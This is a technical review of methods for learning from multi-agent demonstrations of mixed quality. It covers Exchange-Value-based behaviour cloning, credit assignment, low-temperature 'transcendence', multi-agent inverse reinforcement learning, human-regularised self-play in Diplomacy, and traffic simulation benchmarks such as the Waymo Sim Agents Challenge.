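Franzmeyer and colleagues estimate a person's contribution by asking how the group's score would change if somebody else took that person's place. For groups of a fixed size, the Exchange Value of person i is

EVᵢ = (average score of groups that include i) − (average score of groups that do not)

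where both averages cover all possible groups.

The Exchange Value is closely related to the Shapley value, the standard way to divide a group's earnings in game theory. To calculate a Shapley value, imagine the group assembling one person at a time, record how much the score rises when person i joins, and average this over every possible order. The calculation requires scores for groups of different sizes, which are often unavailable. For example, football teams don't field one player, then two, then three. When all group sizes are possible and n people are available,

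EVᵢ = n/(n − 1) × (SVᵢ − v(N)/n)

where SVᵢ is the Shapley value and v(N) is the score of all n people together. The two measures therefore rank people identically. Exchange Values always add up to zero, so a positive value means only that someone contributes more than a typical replacement.

Suppose A, B, C and D contribute 3, 2, 1 and −2, and a pair's score is the sum of its members' contributions:

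| Pair | AB | AC | BC | AD | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Pairs with A average 10/3 and pairs without A average 2/3, so A's Exchange Value is 8/3. The same calculation gives 4/3 for B, 0 for C and −4 for D. When a group's score is the sum of its members' contributions, as it is here, a person's Exchange Value is their own contribution minus the average contribution of everyone else.

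A learner that keeps the best four of the six pairs still imitates D, through the pair AD. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead propose EV2BC, which clones only people whose Exchange Value exceeds a threshold c. It minimises

−Σᵢ Σ log π(aᵢ | s) × 1(EVᵢ > c)

where the inner sum covers person i's recorded actions, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. With c = 0, EV2BC imitates A and B in all their recordings. If every learned agent contributes as much as the average person it copied, the results are:

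| What the learner copies | Average contribution | Score of a learned pair |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 2 |
| The best four pairs | 1.625 | 3.25 |
| The best three pairs | 2 | 4 |
| A and B in all their pairs | 2.5 | 5 |

A stricter cut-off for pairs also removes D, but it discards half the recordings and gives C as much weight as A. EV2BC keeps what A and B did when paired with D, so the training data also shows how competent people respond to a bad partner.

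### Missing groups and anonymous players

Real archives contain only some of the possible groups. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that the estimates are still unbiased if the recorded groups are a random sample, but people often choose their partners or have them assigned. If A is a coach who only plays with the beginner D, AB and AC are missing from the table. A's estimated Exchange Value then falls to 1/3, below B's 3/2 and C's 1/2, although A is the strongest player. If we assume that contributions add up, the four remaining scores determine all four contributions exactly, but comparing simple averages does not use this assumption.

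Even with random groups, someone who appears in two recordings may have been lucky. EV-Clustering reduces this noise by putting people into clusters and estimating one value per cluster from all its members' recordings. It chooses the clusters that make the values vary most across people. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that, if individual contributions are additive, this is equivalent to choosing the clusters whose average contributions differ most. With two clusters in the example, separating D from the other three gives a variance of 3, while putting A with B and C with D gives 2.25. Pairing A with D gives only 0.25 because it hides most of the difference between them. In simulated cooking games, with half of the possible groups observed, clustering reduced the variation in skill within clusters by about 89%.

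Clustering by scores alone fails when the data are fully anonymous, meaning that every player gets a new name in every recording. The recording of A and D has a score of 1, which could come from contributions of 3 and −2, ½ and ½, or −2 and 3. More recordings do not help, because each one adds two more unknown contributions.

When players are anonymous, they have to be grouped by how they act. For the cooking game Overcooked, Franzmeyer and colleagues list how often each player took each action in the 200 most common states, and group players with similar lists. They then adjust the groups to increase the variation in Exchange Values, with a small penalty for moving away from the behavioural grouping. This assumes that people who act alike also contribute alike. The behavioural grouping matched skill well for simulated players, but they warn that it may not for real people, which they could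 not check because their human data are anonymous.

### Results in three games

The experiments compare EV2BC with cloning everyone and with cloning only the highest-scoring groups. In each test, a single learned policy controls every member of the new group.

The StarCraft demonstrators came from a pool of 200 agents saved at the start, middle and end of training. The dataset contains games by 100 random groups. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare soup together in one of two kitchens, Cramped Room or Coordination Ring. The adversarial datasets come from 100 simulated cooks, a quarter of whom actively obstruct the work, for example by standing where their partner needs to be. In the commons game, agents take units from a shared pool that grows by 25% per step.

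| Average score | Cloning everyone | Cloning the best groups | EV2BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 12.1 | 15.4 | 17.4 |
| StarCraft, 3s_vs_5z | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.3 |
| StarCraft, 6h_vs_8z | 8.6 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Cramped Room, adversarial | 41 | 65 | 104 |
| Cramped Room, human | 153 | 163 | 171 |
| Coordination Ring, adversarial | 10.4 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Coordination Ring, human | 105 | 102 | 115 |
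| Commons, 120 demonstrators, units taken | 39 | 77 | 270 |

Choosing individuals succeeds most clearly in the adversarial Cramped Room, where many pairs combine a good cook with a saboteur and EV2BC can keep the cook and drop the saboteur. The improvement on human data in the same kitchen is smaller. EV2BC gains 18 points over cloning everyone, but selecting whole groups gains 10 of these, and the other 8 are close to the variation between runs.

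The StarCraft results depend on filtering by group score as well as on Exchange Values. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that first removing recordings with low group scores helped significantly, so in these experiments EV2BC copies good individuals in good groups. They suggest that some agents block all progress in the low-scoring games, so a good teammate does little worth copying.

The 120 demonstrators in the commons game are ten copies each of 12 agents that follow simple rules, such as "take 3 units per step" or "take 10% of the pool". EV2BC also did best when the score was the final size of the pool (8,123, against 2,029 for cloning all the demonstrators) or the smallest amount taken by any agent (33.1 against 1.8).

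The group that EV2BC learned was still far from efficient, at least in the smaller version of the game with 12 demonstrators and groups of three. It took 343 units in total over 50 steps. The pool starts at 200 units, so three agents could together have taken 50 per step, or 2,500 in total, and left the pool at its starting size.

In the adversarial Coordination Ring, choosing whole groups scored 14.6 and EV2BC scored 12.4. The difference is smaller than either method's standard deviation across runs, so it could be chance. A real advantage is also plausible. The average score in this dataset was only 3, compared with 17 in the adversarial Cramped Room, so it is hard to tell from most recordings who was at fault. If one saboteur is enough to ruin a game, both cooks in a high-scoring game must be good, so the best groups contain nobody who needs to be removed.

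### When someone's value depends on their partners

A single number per member describes a group well only if the members' contributions roughly add up. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) includes a proof that fixed individual numbers can account for every group's value only if the members do not interact. When members do interact, averages such as the Shapley value are still well defined and can be useful for training, but they no longer predict how a particular group will perform.

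In the commons game, how much the other agents take can determine whether one agent's behaviour is harmless or ruinous. Suppose one agent in a group of ten takes 10 units per step. If the other nine take 3 each, the group takes 37 in total and the pool keeps growing. If they take 5 each, the group takes 55, slightly more than the initial growth of 50, and the pool is empty after 11 steps.

Incompatible conventions cause a different problem, because an Exchange Value measures how well someone fits in with the other people in the archive, which is the same as skill only if good partners are interchangeable. If two people keep left and two keep right, and a pair scores 1 for passing safely and 0 for colliding, everyone's Exchange Value is zero and EV2BC has no basis for choosing between them. With three left-keepers and one right-keeper, the values are 1/3 for each left-keeper and −1 for the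 right-keeper. Cloning the people with positive values then gives a team that follows the majority, always keeping left and never colliding. But the right-keeper was as skilled as the others and had a low value only because no one else in the archive kept right.

EV2BC also uses one policy for every player, so it suits games in which players can swap places. It would work badly in football, where a goalkeeper and a striker have to play differently.

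### Crediting actions instead of people

Exchange Values also rest on the assumption that each person behaves similarly in every recording, which Franzmeyer and colleagues say future work should address. A driver may be patient on the way home and reckless when late for work. Because the driver's Exchange Value would average over both trips, EV2BC would copy either all of the driver's behaviour or none of it.

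*Learning from Good Trajectories in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) rates each agent separately in each recording. The method trains a network to split the team's reward at every step into individual shares. Agents of the same type then learn from one another's recordings, with more weight on those in which the recorded agent earned more. The tests used StarCraft teams in which some members played reasonably well and others played at random. On 3s_vs_5z, the recorded teams scored 7.0, cloning scored 7.6 and the new method scored 17.8.

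This method is reinforcement learning from recordings, so part of the gain comes from using rewards to improve the policy. It also requires a team reward at every step. A 100-step game therefore provides 100 totals from which to work out the individual shares, whereas Franzmeyer and colleagues have one final score per game.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning* (Xu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to individual actions. Its robots are controlled by large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A critic network learns to predict the final result from the current state alone, then with the first robot's action added, then with both robots' actions. Each robot's credit is the change in the prediction when its action is added. If the prediction goes from −60 to −50 and then to −80, the first robot gets +10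 and the second −30. The model then trains only on actions with positive credit, so it can learn from a robot that did well in a failed attempt.

In simulation, this stage raised the success rate by an average of 8 percentage points over eight tasks. On three tasks with two real robot arms, it added 34 points. These gains include the effect of new data, because the researchers also collected human demonstrations from starting positions where the robots always failed. On four of the harder simulated tasks, success rose from 43% to 50% without those demonstrations and to 56% with them. Xu and colleagues do not compare individual credit with keeping whole successful attempts, so how much of the improvement came from credit assignment is unknown. Most of the recordings came from the robots' own attempts, so the tests provide little evidence about human demonstrators of mixed skill.

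Credit for single actions can also depend on the order in which the critic evaluates the agents, which Xu and colleagues fix arbitrarily. Suppose two drivers at a merge each go half the time, and the merge succeeds only if exactly one of them goes. If both go, the predicted chance of success is 50% before the critic takes either action into account, still 50% after the first driver's action, and zero after the second's, so the second driver gets all the blame. Reversing the order shifts the blame to the other driver. *COSAC* (2026) describes the division of a shared reward as underdetermined. It deals with teams whose members act one after another, which gives them a natural order that drivers choosing at the same moment lack. It credits each agent with its direct contribution and with its effect on those who act later.

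### Where does the group's score come from?

All these ways of dividing credit within a team need someone to supply a score or reward, and the choice of score affects who counts as skilled. In the commons game, judging groups by the final size of the pool favours people who take almost nothing, even if nobody benefits from what they leave behind. Judging by total consumption favours people who take as much as the pool can sustain. A traffic score that counts only incidents would give full marks to two drivers who stop and wait indefinitely.

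*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests whether measures computed from behaviour alone can replace reward-based credit. Its experiments use trained agents and assume that their learning has converged. Many people in an archive of mixed-skill play are still learning, so the assumption fails for the people whom imitation learning has to identify.

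## Can the learner do better than every demonstrator?

A learner that copies only the best members of a group will be about as good as those members. To do better than all of them, it needs more than a record of their actions. It can assume that people make different mistakes, which cancel out when it combines their demonstrations. It can also infer what people wanted and then pursue it more skilfully than they did. Or a designer can supply the true reward, and the demonstrations then serve mainly to keep the learner compatible with people.

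### Averaging out independent mistakes

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term as a model trained only to imitate earning more than its best demonstrator. Ordinary cloning cannot achieve this in the paper's setting, where every demonstrator acts in the same situations equally often. With unlimited data, the clone's action probabilities are the average of the demonstrators', so its expected reward is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best demonstrator's.

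Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable action, can make a clone better than every demonstrator. At temperatures near zero, the clone always takes the action that was most common in the data, as if the demonstrators had voted. Suppose every driver handles a merge correctly 70% of the time and otherwise makes one of two mistakes at random. Without the lower temperature, the clone is also right 70% of the time. With it, the clone is always right. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low-temperature model beats every demonstrator exactly when the policy of always taking the most common action does. Lowering the temperature also works if each demonstrator is good in different situations and acts randomly elsewhere.

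They tested the idea by training models on transcripts of human chess games from Lichess, excluding players above a set rating. They rated each model from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding blunders in a few important positions. The model's choice also matched Stockfish's best move more often, 30% of the time instead of 23%.

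Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its data were less diverse. Random slips may explain the difference between a player rated 1000 and one rated 1500, but they do not explain the difference between 1500 and 2000. Moves did vary less in the higher-rated games, although the researchers could measure this only in common positions, which exclude most of the middle of the game.

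In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect with simulated experts who write about fictional facts. When each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, a model trained on 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. The right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong answer, which it can be without a majority because independent errors are spread over many wrong answers.

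But people often share misconceptions, and then the vote gives the wrong answer. If 60% of drivers stop at the end of a ramp when they should keep moving, a clone stops 60% of the time and a low-temperature clone always stops. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still outperform its sources if experts contribute more data on the subjects they know best. Team recordings may already have some of this skew toward experts. In a cooking game, for example, only competent pairs finish a soup, so most of the data on serving it come from them.

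### Why a vote can break up a team

In chess, only one player moves at a time. When several agents act at once, letting each take its own most common action can produce a combination that nobody demonstrated:

| Agent 1's action | Agent 2's action | Share of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40% |
| B | B | 30% |
| B | C | 30% |

Agent 1 plays B in 60% of the recordings, so B wins the vote for agent 1. Agent 2 plays A in 40% and the other two actions in 30% each, so A wins the vote for agent 2. The learned team therefore plays (B, A), which could be a collision even if every recorded team was competent.

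Voting on whole combinations avoids this by choosing (A, A). The agents can then act on that choice without a shared signal, provided they all see the same state and use the same model of the team. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million combinations, so most would appear once or never in the demonstrations, and the vote would be unreliable.

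In the corridor, low temperature helps if one convention is clearly more common. If 90% of pairs keep left, two ordinary clones collide 18% of the time, while two low-temperature clones always keep left. If the split is nearly even, two separately trained agents may disagree about which convention is more common, with one estimating that 51% of pairs keep left and the other 49%. At low temperature, the first always keeps left and the second always keeps right, so they collide every time. Low temperature also hurts in games like rock-paper-scissors, because a learner whose demonstrators chose rock slightly more often would always play rock.

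### Excusing mistakes as noise

Inverse reinforcement learning could in principle correct demonstrators' errors by separating what people wanted from how well they pursued it. This requires a model of how people make mistakes. The usual model is noisy rationality, which assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(η × value), where η measures how rational the person is. Someone choosing between actions worth 1 and 0 takes the better one 73% of the time if η is 1 and 95% of the time if η is 3. A learner that infers the two values from this imperfect behaviour can take the better action every time.

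Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the model to several agents. A Nash equilibrium is unsuitable because it assumes that nobody takes an inferior action. In their alternative, the agents take turns revising their actions, each choosing by the noisy rule in response to the others' current actions. The joint policy is the distribution of actions that this process settles into. If two walkers earn 1 for passing and 0 for colliding, and η is 3, they both keep left 48% of the time, both keep right 48%, and collide about 5%. The model can therefore describe an archive of mixed conventions, although agents that act separately still cannot reproduce it.

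MA-AIRL trains a discriminator for each agent, as adversarial imitation does, but structures it so that a reward can be extracted after training. Each discriminator contains an estimated reward g(s, a) plus a correction γh(s′) − h(s). Adding a correction of this form to an agent's reward does not change the game's Nash equilibria, so demonstrations cannot be used to tell whether it belongs to the true reward. Giving the correction a separate term helps keep it out of g.

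In a task where three agents had to reach three landmarks, the demonstrators scored −43.2, MA-AIRL −47.5, the earlier method of Song and colleagues −52.8, and random behaviour −391. In a communication task, MA-AIRL nearly matched the demonstrators. It came closest to beating them in a competitive task, where an expert opponent scored −7.4 against the learned adversary and −6.8 against the expert adversary, and results varied by about 0.3 between runs. But the demonstrators were agents trained on the true reward, so these tests do not show whether the method can correct the errors of weaker demonstrators.

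### Many rewards explain the same play

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the ambiguity of rewards with the Stag Hunt. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare. Suppose the recordings show both always hunting the stag. If this is a Nash equilibrium, then neither hunter would gain by switching to the hare alone. The recordings say nothing else about the rewards, so both columns below fit them equally well:

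| What the hunters do | True rewards | Inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt the stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| First hunts the stag, second the hare | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| First hunts the hare, second the stag | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt the hare | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |

One hunter chasing the stag while the other chases the hare is also an equilibrium under the inferred rewards. A learner that optimised these rewards could settle on this equilibrium, and both hunters would then earn nothing in the true game. The problem is milder with a single agent, because all optimal policies for a given reward have the same value.

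Noisy play provides more information, because people occasionally try every action. Even so, Freihaut and Ramponi show that it generally reveals only averages. In a game with one step, if player 1 takes action a with probability μ(a) and player 2 takes action b with probability ν(b), then

Σ_b ν(b) R(a, b) = (1/η) log μ(a) + constant.

The left side is the average reward of action a against the partner's actual behaviour. Suppose M brakes 20% of the time when R pushes in at the merge. If R gets a reward of 2 for pushing in when M brakes and 0 otherwise, the average reward for pushing in is 0.4. If R got 0.4 for pushing in whatever M did, the average would be the same, and so would R's behaviour. But if M always braked, R would usually push in under the first reward function and usually yield under the second.

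Freihaut and Ramponi give a case where two averages are enough to work out the incentives. The game is symmetric, and the learner knows how noisy each hunter is. The noisier hunter hunts the stag 78% of the time, and the other does so 89% of the time. Because the two hunters face partners with different habits, the learner gets two equations. Solving them shows that the stag is better by 3 if the partner also hunts it, and that the hare is better by about 1 if the partner hunts the hare. This rules out the inferred rewards in the table.

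It still leaves open what is best for the pair. Suppose each hunter also received 5 whenever the other hunted the hare. Neither hunter's own choice would affect this bonus, so their behaviour would stay the same. But hunting hares would now earn them 6 each, twice what they would earn by hunting the stag together. A learner trying to improve the group's result could therefore not determine which equilibrium to aim for.

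Stronger assumptions can remove the ambiguity. Freihaut and Ramponi recover the reward up to a constant in zero-sum games where the reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's action. In a one-step game, however, this assumption means no player's best action depends on another's, which excludes coordination. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives other conditions for identifying rewards from noisy play in zero-sum games.

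The alternative is to observe people with different partners. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. It gives an example in which a leader that watches the follower respond to one fixed policy cannot reliably learn a good policy for itself, however many responses it sees. If the leader instead chooses each policy to make the follower's response as informative as possible, its loss falls in proportion to 1/√K after K responses, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on this rate. The guarantee covers only one-step games with noisily rational followers, and games with changing states remain an open problem.

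A learner with a fixed archive cannot run such experiments, but an archive of mixed groups may already contain the variation the learner needs. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that seeing each agent in two different groups can be enough to recover that agent's own rewards up to a constant, if the groups differ in the right way. For example, seeing a driver merge alongside both cautious and aggressive partners reveals more about the driver's own rewards than seeing the driver always merge with the same partner.

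### A shared error looks like a preference

A noisy-rationality model treats common actions as valuable and rare ones as mistakes. If nearly every driver stops at the end of the ramp, the model's simplest explanation is that drivers like stopping there. Optimising the inferred reward would then produce cars that stop even more reliably than people do.

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021) reviews how methods deal with random slips and with systematic errors, or biases. In one example of a bias, a football player favours physically close options and so shoots when a pass to a distant teammate would be better. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can account for random slips, but it would infer from this player's biased choices that the player values shooting.

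Correcting such an error requires a model of the bias. Bergerson describes single-agent methods that infer short-sightedness together with a person's preferences, and a multi-agent method that estimates how many steps ahead people reason about one another. These methods can correct only the biases they model. *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2018) allows for imperfect experts in zero-sum games but assumes they perform "decently well".

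*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces a model of the demonstrators' errors with a declared limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Suppose drivers in one town always stop at the end of the ramp, and we declare that this may be far from optimal. A reward that penalises stopping then remains possible. If drivers in a second town merge without stopping and we declare them almost optimal, we rule out rewards under which stopping is much better.

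Kim and colleagues' method can recover suitable rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided the demonstrators vary enough. They also construct datasets on which their error bound is as small as desired, while a noisy-rationality method and a ranking method keep a constant error. These results are for single agents. With several agents, how far a person falls short of optimal depends on their partners, so it would be harder to declare a limit on each person's shortfall.

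### MAMQL and its demonstrators

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, present a more recent method for inferring rewards, MAMQL. A critic that evaluates every combination of actions is difficult to turn into separate policies, because each agent's best action depends on what the others will do. MAMQL instead gives agent i a critic that averages over the others' current policies:

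Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)], with a₋ᵢ drawn from π₋ᵢ.

Agent i then chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(ηQ̄ᵢ). Since the critic determines the policy, MAMQL needs no discriminator. It trains the critic so that the implied rewards are high for the demonstrators' actions, while limiting the values the critic assigns to the learners' own play. It also trains a second network to produce a reward over joint actions whose averages match those implied by the critic. As in Freihaut and Ramponi's analysis, many joint rewards share the same averages.

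The tests used three simulated environments. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour and can earn more by collecting purple gems together. The other two were Overcooked and an intersection that four cars try to cross without colliding. The average rewards were:

| Method | Gems (first agent) | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| Cloning | 4.55 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
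| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
| Single-agent method extended to joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |

MAMQL clearly outperforms the other learners but never the demonstrators, and in Overcooked its reward is little more than half of theirs. MA-AIRL did worse than cloning in two of the tasks, although it came close to the demonstrators in the tests by Yu and colleagues. The ranking of these methods therefore seems to depend heavily on the task or the implementation.

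The MAMQL paper discusses suboptimal human data as a motivation, but its demonstrators were not chosen to be suboptimal. They were agents trained by reinforcement learning, and the researchers gave the Gems agents extra rewards to help them learn to approach the purple gems. Haynam and colleagues list their "simulated" experts as a limitation and note that their noisy-rationality model may not capture human biases. The experiments show that MAMQL can imitate competent agents with mixed motives, but not that it can learn good play from bad demonstrations.

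### Known rewards, held close to human play

If the designer knows the reward, as in most games, the learner can discover better actions than the demonstrators' by trying them. Reinforcement learning through self-play has produced superhuman chess and Go players without any human data. These are two-player zero-sum games, in which an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. When success depends partly on cooperation, self-play can settle on a convention that works with copies of the learner but fails with people.

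*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem in Diplomacy, a board game about controlling Europe. Seven players move at the same time and compete for 34 supply centres. They need one another's help to advance, but in the no-press version they cannot send messages and can signal their intentions only through their moves. An earlier agent, DORA, trained by self-play without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version but did poorly in the full game with other kinds of players.

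Their solution begins with a policy τᵢ cloned from human games, which they call the anchor. Each player then maximises its reward minus a penalty for departing from the anchor:

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where uᵢ is the player's expected reward and KL is the distance measure that MisoDICE uses. If the other players' behaviour is fixed and action a has value Q(a), the best policy is

πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

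The first factor favours the actions people usually take, while the second favours those that earn more reward. Suppose people choose an action only 1% of the time, although it is better than their usual one by 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the agent chooses it about 3% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it does so more than 99% of the time. A known reward can therefore correct even an error that almost everyone makes, which neither voting nor noisy rationality can do.

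The penalty also preserves compatibility with people, because it favors their convention over others that earn the same reward. In the corridor, suppose 90% of people keep left, and walkers earn 1 for passing and 0 for colliding. Two copies trained by ordinary self-play could learn to keep right, which earns them just as much but makes them collide with most people. With λ = 1, keeping right is no longer a stable convention. Even if its partner always kept right, a copy would keep left 77% of the time, and the two copies end up keeping left about 96% of the time.

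With λ = 0.1, however, the reward outweighs the anchor, and two copies that both keep right have little incentive to change. A small penalty produces stronger play but gives less protection against drifting away from human conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues deal with this by drawing every player's λ at random from a range during planning, to represent a population of both human-like and more calculating players. The agent then chooses its own move with a low λ, so in effect it plays strongly against players it expects to behave roughly like people.

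On each turn, the agent considers up to 30 likely actions per player, estimates the value of the resulting positions with a neural network, and searches for an equilibrium of the penalised game. It trains its networks on self-play games that use the same procedure, and the anchor stays fixed throughout.

### Results against human players

The researchers tested two versions of the agent, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. A player's score depends on the squares of the numbers of supply centres, and the average is 1/7, or about 14%. The ranks below are by Elo rating among the 43 participants, human and artificial, who played at least five games:

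| Agent | How it was trained | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | To exploit cloned human players | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the tournament shows expert-level play but does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than BRBot. The difference from BRBot was clearer in a larger test against other artificial players, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%. The people in the tournament also may not have been the ones whose games trained the anchor. Even so, these results are much stronger evidence than the reward-inference experiments that a learner can surpass typical demonstrators.

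Three expert players also judged the agents' moves without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three picked one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

Starting from human play was not enough to keep an agent compatible. An agent that began with the cloned policy and then trained by ordinary self-play became worse at predicting human moves and scored only 15% against the artificial players. Diplodocus-High became much stronger during training while still predicting human moves well. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that BRBot has a different weakness, overfitting to the clones it trained against, which make bad moves more often than real people do.

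Newer work uses the same kind of penalty. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reports that agents trained with no penalty, or with a penalty weight of only 0.01, moved far from the cloned human policy, while agents with larger weights drifted at first, then moved closer to it. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) applies a similar penalty to simulated driving.

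The penalty discourages departures from a convention whether the convention is useful or poor. A learner with a low λ will find a better way of merging if it helps the first driver who adopts it. But if it works only once everyone has changed, a driver who tries it alone among people does worse, so an agent that models its partners as human-like will keep merging the old way.

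## What do driving models learn from ordinary drivers?

Most traffic recordings come from cameras or passing test cars that capture whoever is on the road. Developers train models to imitate these drivers as if they were experts. Driving therefore shows what imitation learning produces when data are plentiful but the demonstrators' skill is unknown.

### What a traffic recording contains

Driving datasets vary widely in size. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) used NGSIM, which has 45 minutes of traffic from each of two US highways. *Human-Like Autonomous Driving on Dense Traffic* (Yildirim and Fallah, 2023) used highD, which has 60 drone recordings of a 420-metre stretch of German motorway. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the self-driving car company Waymo, is much larger, with about 576,000 nine-second scenes cut with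 some overlap from 20-second segments.

All three list the positions and speeds of road users several times a second, but do not include the drivers' skill or goals. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) points out that goals are hard to extract reliably because nobody can observe them. For example, a car that slows before a junction may be looking for a parking space or giving way.

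Crashes and close calls are also rare, so, as Yildirim and Fallah note, a learner has almost no examples of the situations where mistakes matter most. Finally, each real scene has only one recorded outcome, whereas experimenters can rerun a simulated merge many times and count how often each car goes first.

### Simulating traffic and controlling a car

Developers use models of human driving to simulate traffic and to control real cars, and bad driving in the data is a defect only for the second use. A traffic simulator should reproduce what people do, including their mistakes, so that developers can test a self-driving car against them. If 2% of drivers pull out of a side road without looking, 2% of the cars in a perfect simulator should too. A controller for a real car should get its passengers to their destination safely and comfortably, so it should never copy this mistake.

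Montali and colleagues observed this tension in their competition, where several teams discarded simulated futures that contained collisions. People prefer futures without collisions, but distracted drivers exist, and a simulator without them makes a poor self-driving car look safe. Replaying recordings has the opposite fault, because the replayed cars never move aside for anyone and so seem more aggressive than real drivers.

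*Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) states that the best policy for controlling a self-driving car is the one that does best on measures such as collisions, rather than the one that matches the distribution of human driving.

### From one car to a hundred

Early driving models learned to control one car while all the others followed their recorded paths. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues used such a model to control many cars at once, its errors grew rapidly with the number of cars. The model had trained among recorded human drivers, but now it controlled the surrounding cars too. A small error by one car put nearby cars in unfamiliar situations, where the model made further errors.

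PS-GAIL uses adversarial imitation to train many cars in the same simulation. All the cars share one policy, and one critic network rewards each car for behaving like the recorded drivers. Training starts with a few controlled cars, adds ten at a time, and ends with 100. In 20-second tests with 100 controlled cars, PS-GAIL stayed closer to the recorded positions and speeds than the single-car model did. It also had fewer collisions, less hard braking and less driving off the road. Its errors still grew with the number of controlled cars, but much more slowly than the single-car model's.

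PS-GAIL assumes that every driver has the same reward, which depends only on the situation and the driver's own action. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true of real traffic. Cars can still behave differently because each is in a different situation. But the critic rewards a car for resembling any driver in the data, so PS-GAIL reduces drift without separating good drivers from bad ones.

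### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The standard benchmark for traffic models is now a public competition that Waymo launched in 2023. A model receives a map, the traffic lights and about one second of movement. It must then simulate the next eight seconds 32 times for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians in the scene. The rules require the simulated agents to observe the updated scene and react ten times a second. The self-driving car's policy must be separate from that of the other agents, so that developers can replace it with the software they want to test.

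The realism score measures how probable the recorded outcome is according to the 32 simulations. For each measurement, such as a car's speed, the evaluation makes a histogram of the simulated values and looks up the probability p of each recorded value. It averages over the T time steps on a logarithmic scale:

m = exp((1/T) Σₜ log p(recorded value at time t))

The final score is a weighted average of these m over all measurements and scenes. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the weights for 2025. Collisions and driving off the road count for 25% each. Distance to the nearest road user and time to collision count for 10% each. Red-light violations, distance to the road edge and four measures of speed and acceleration count for 5% each.

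These are some of the results under the 2025 rules:

| Model | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Every agent keeps its speed and direction | 0.399 |
| CNeVA, with adjustable driving behaviour (2026) | 0.715 |
| SMART, trained by cloning | 0.7814 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7844 |
| SMART with CAT-K fine-tuning | 0.7846 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 |

Pei and colleagues' SMART-R1 ranked first when submitted, but the gap between plain cloning and first place is only 0.0044. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), which presents CNeVA, reported in July 2026 that imitation models without adjustable behaviour still held most of the top places.

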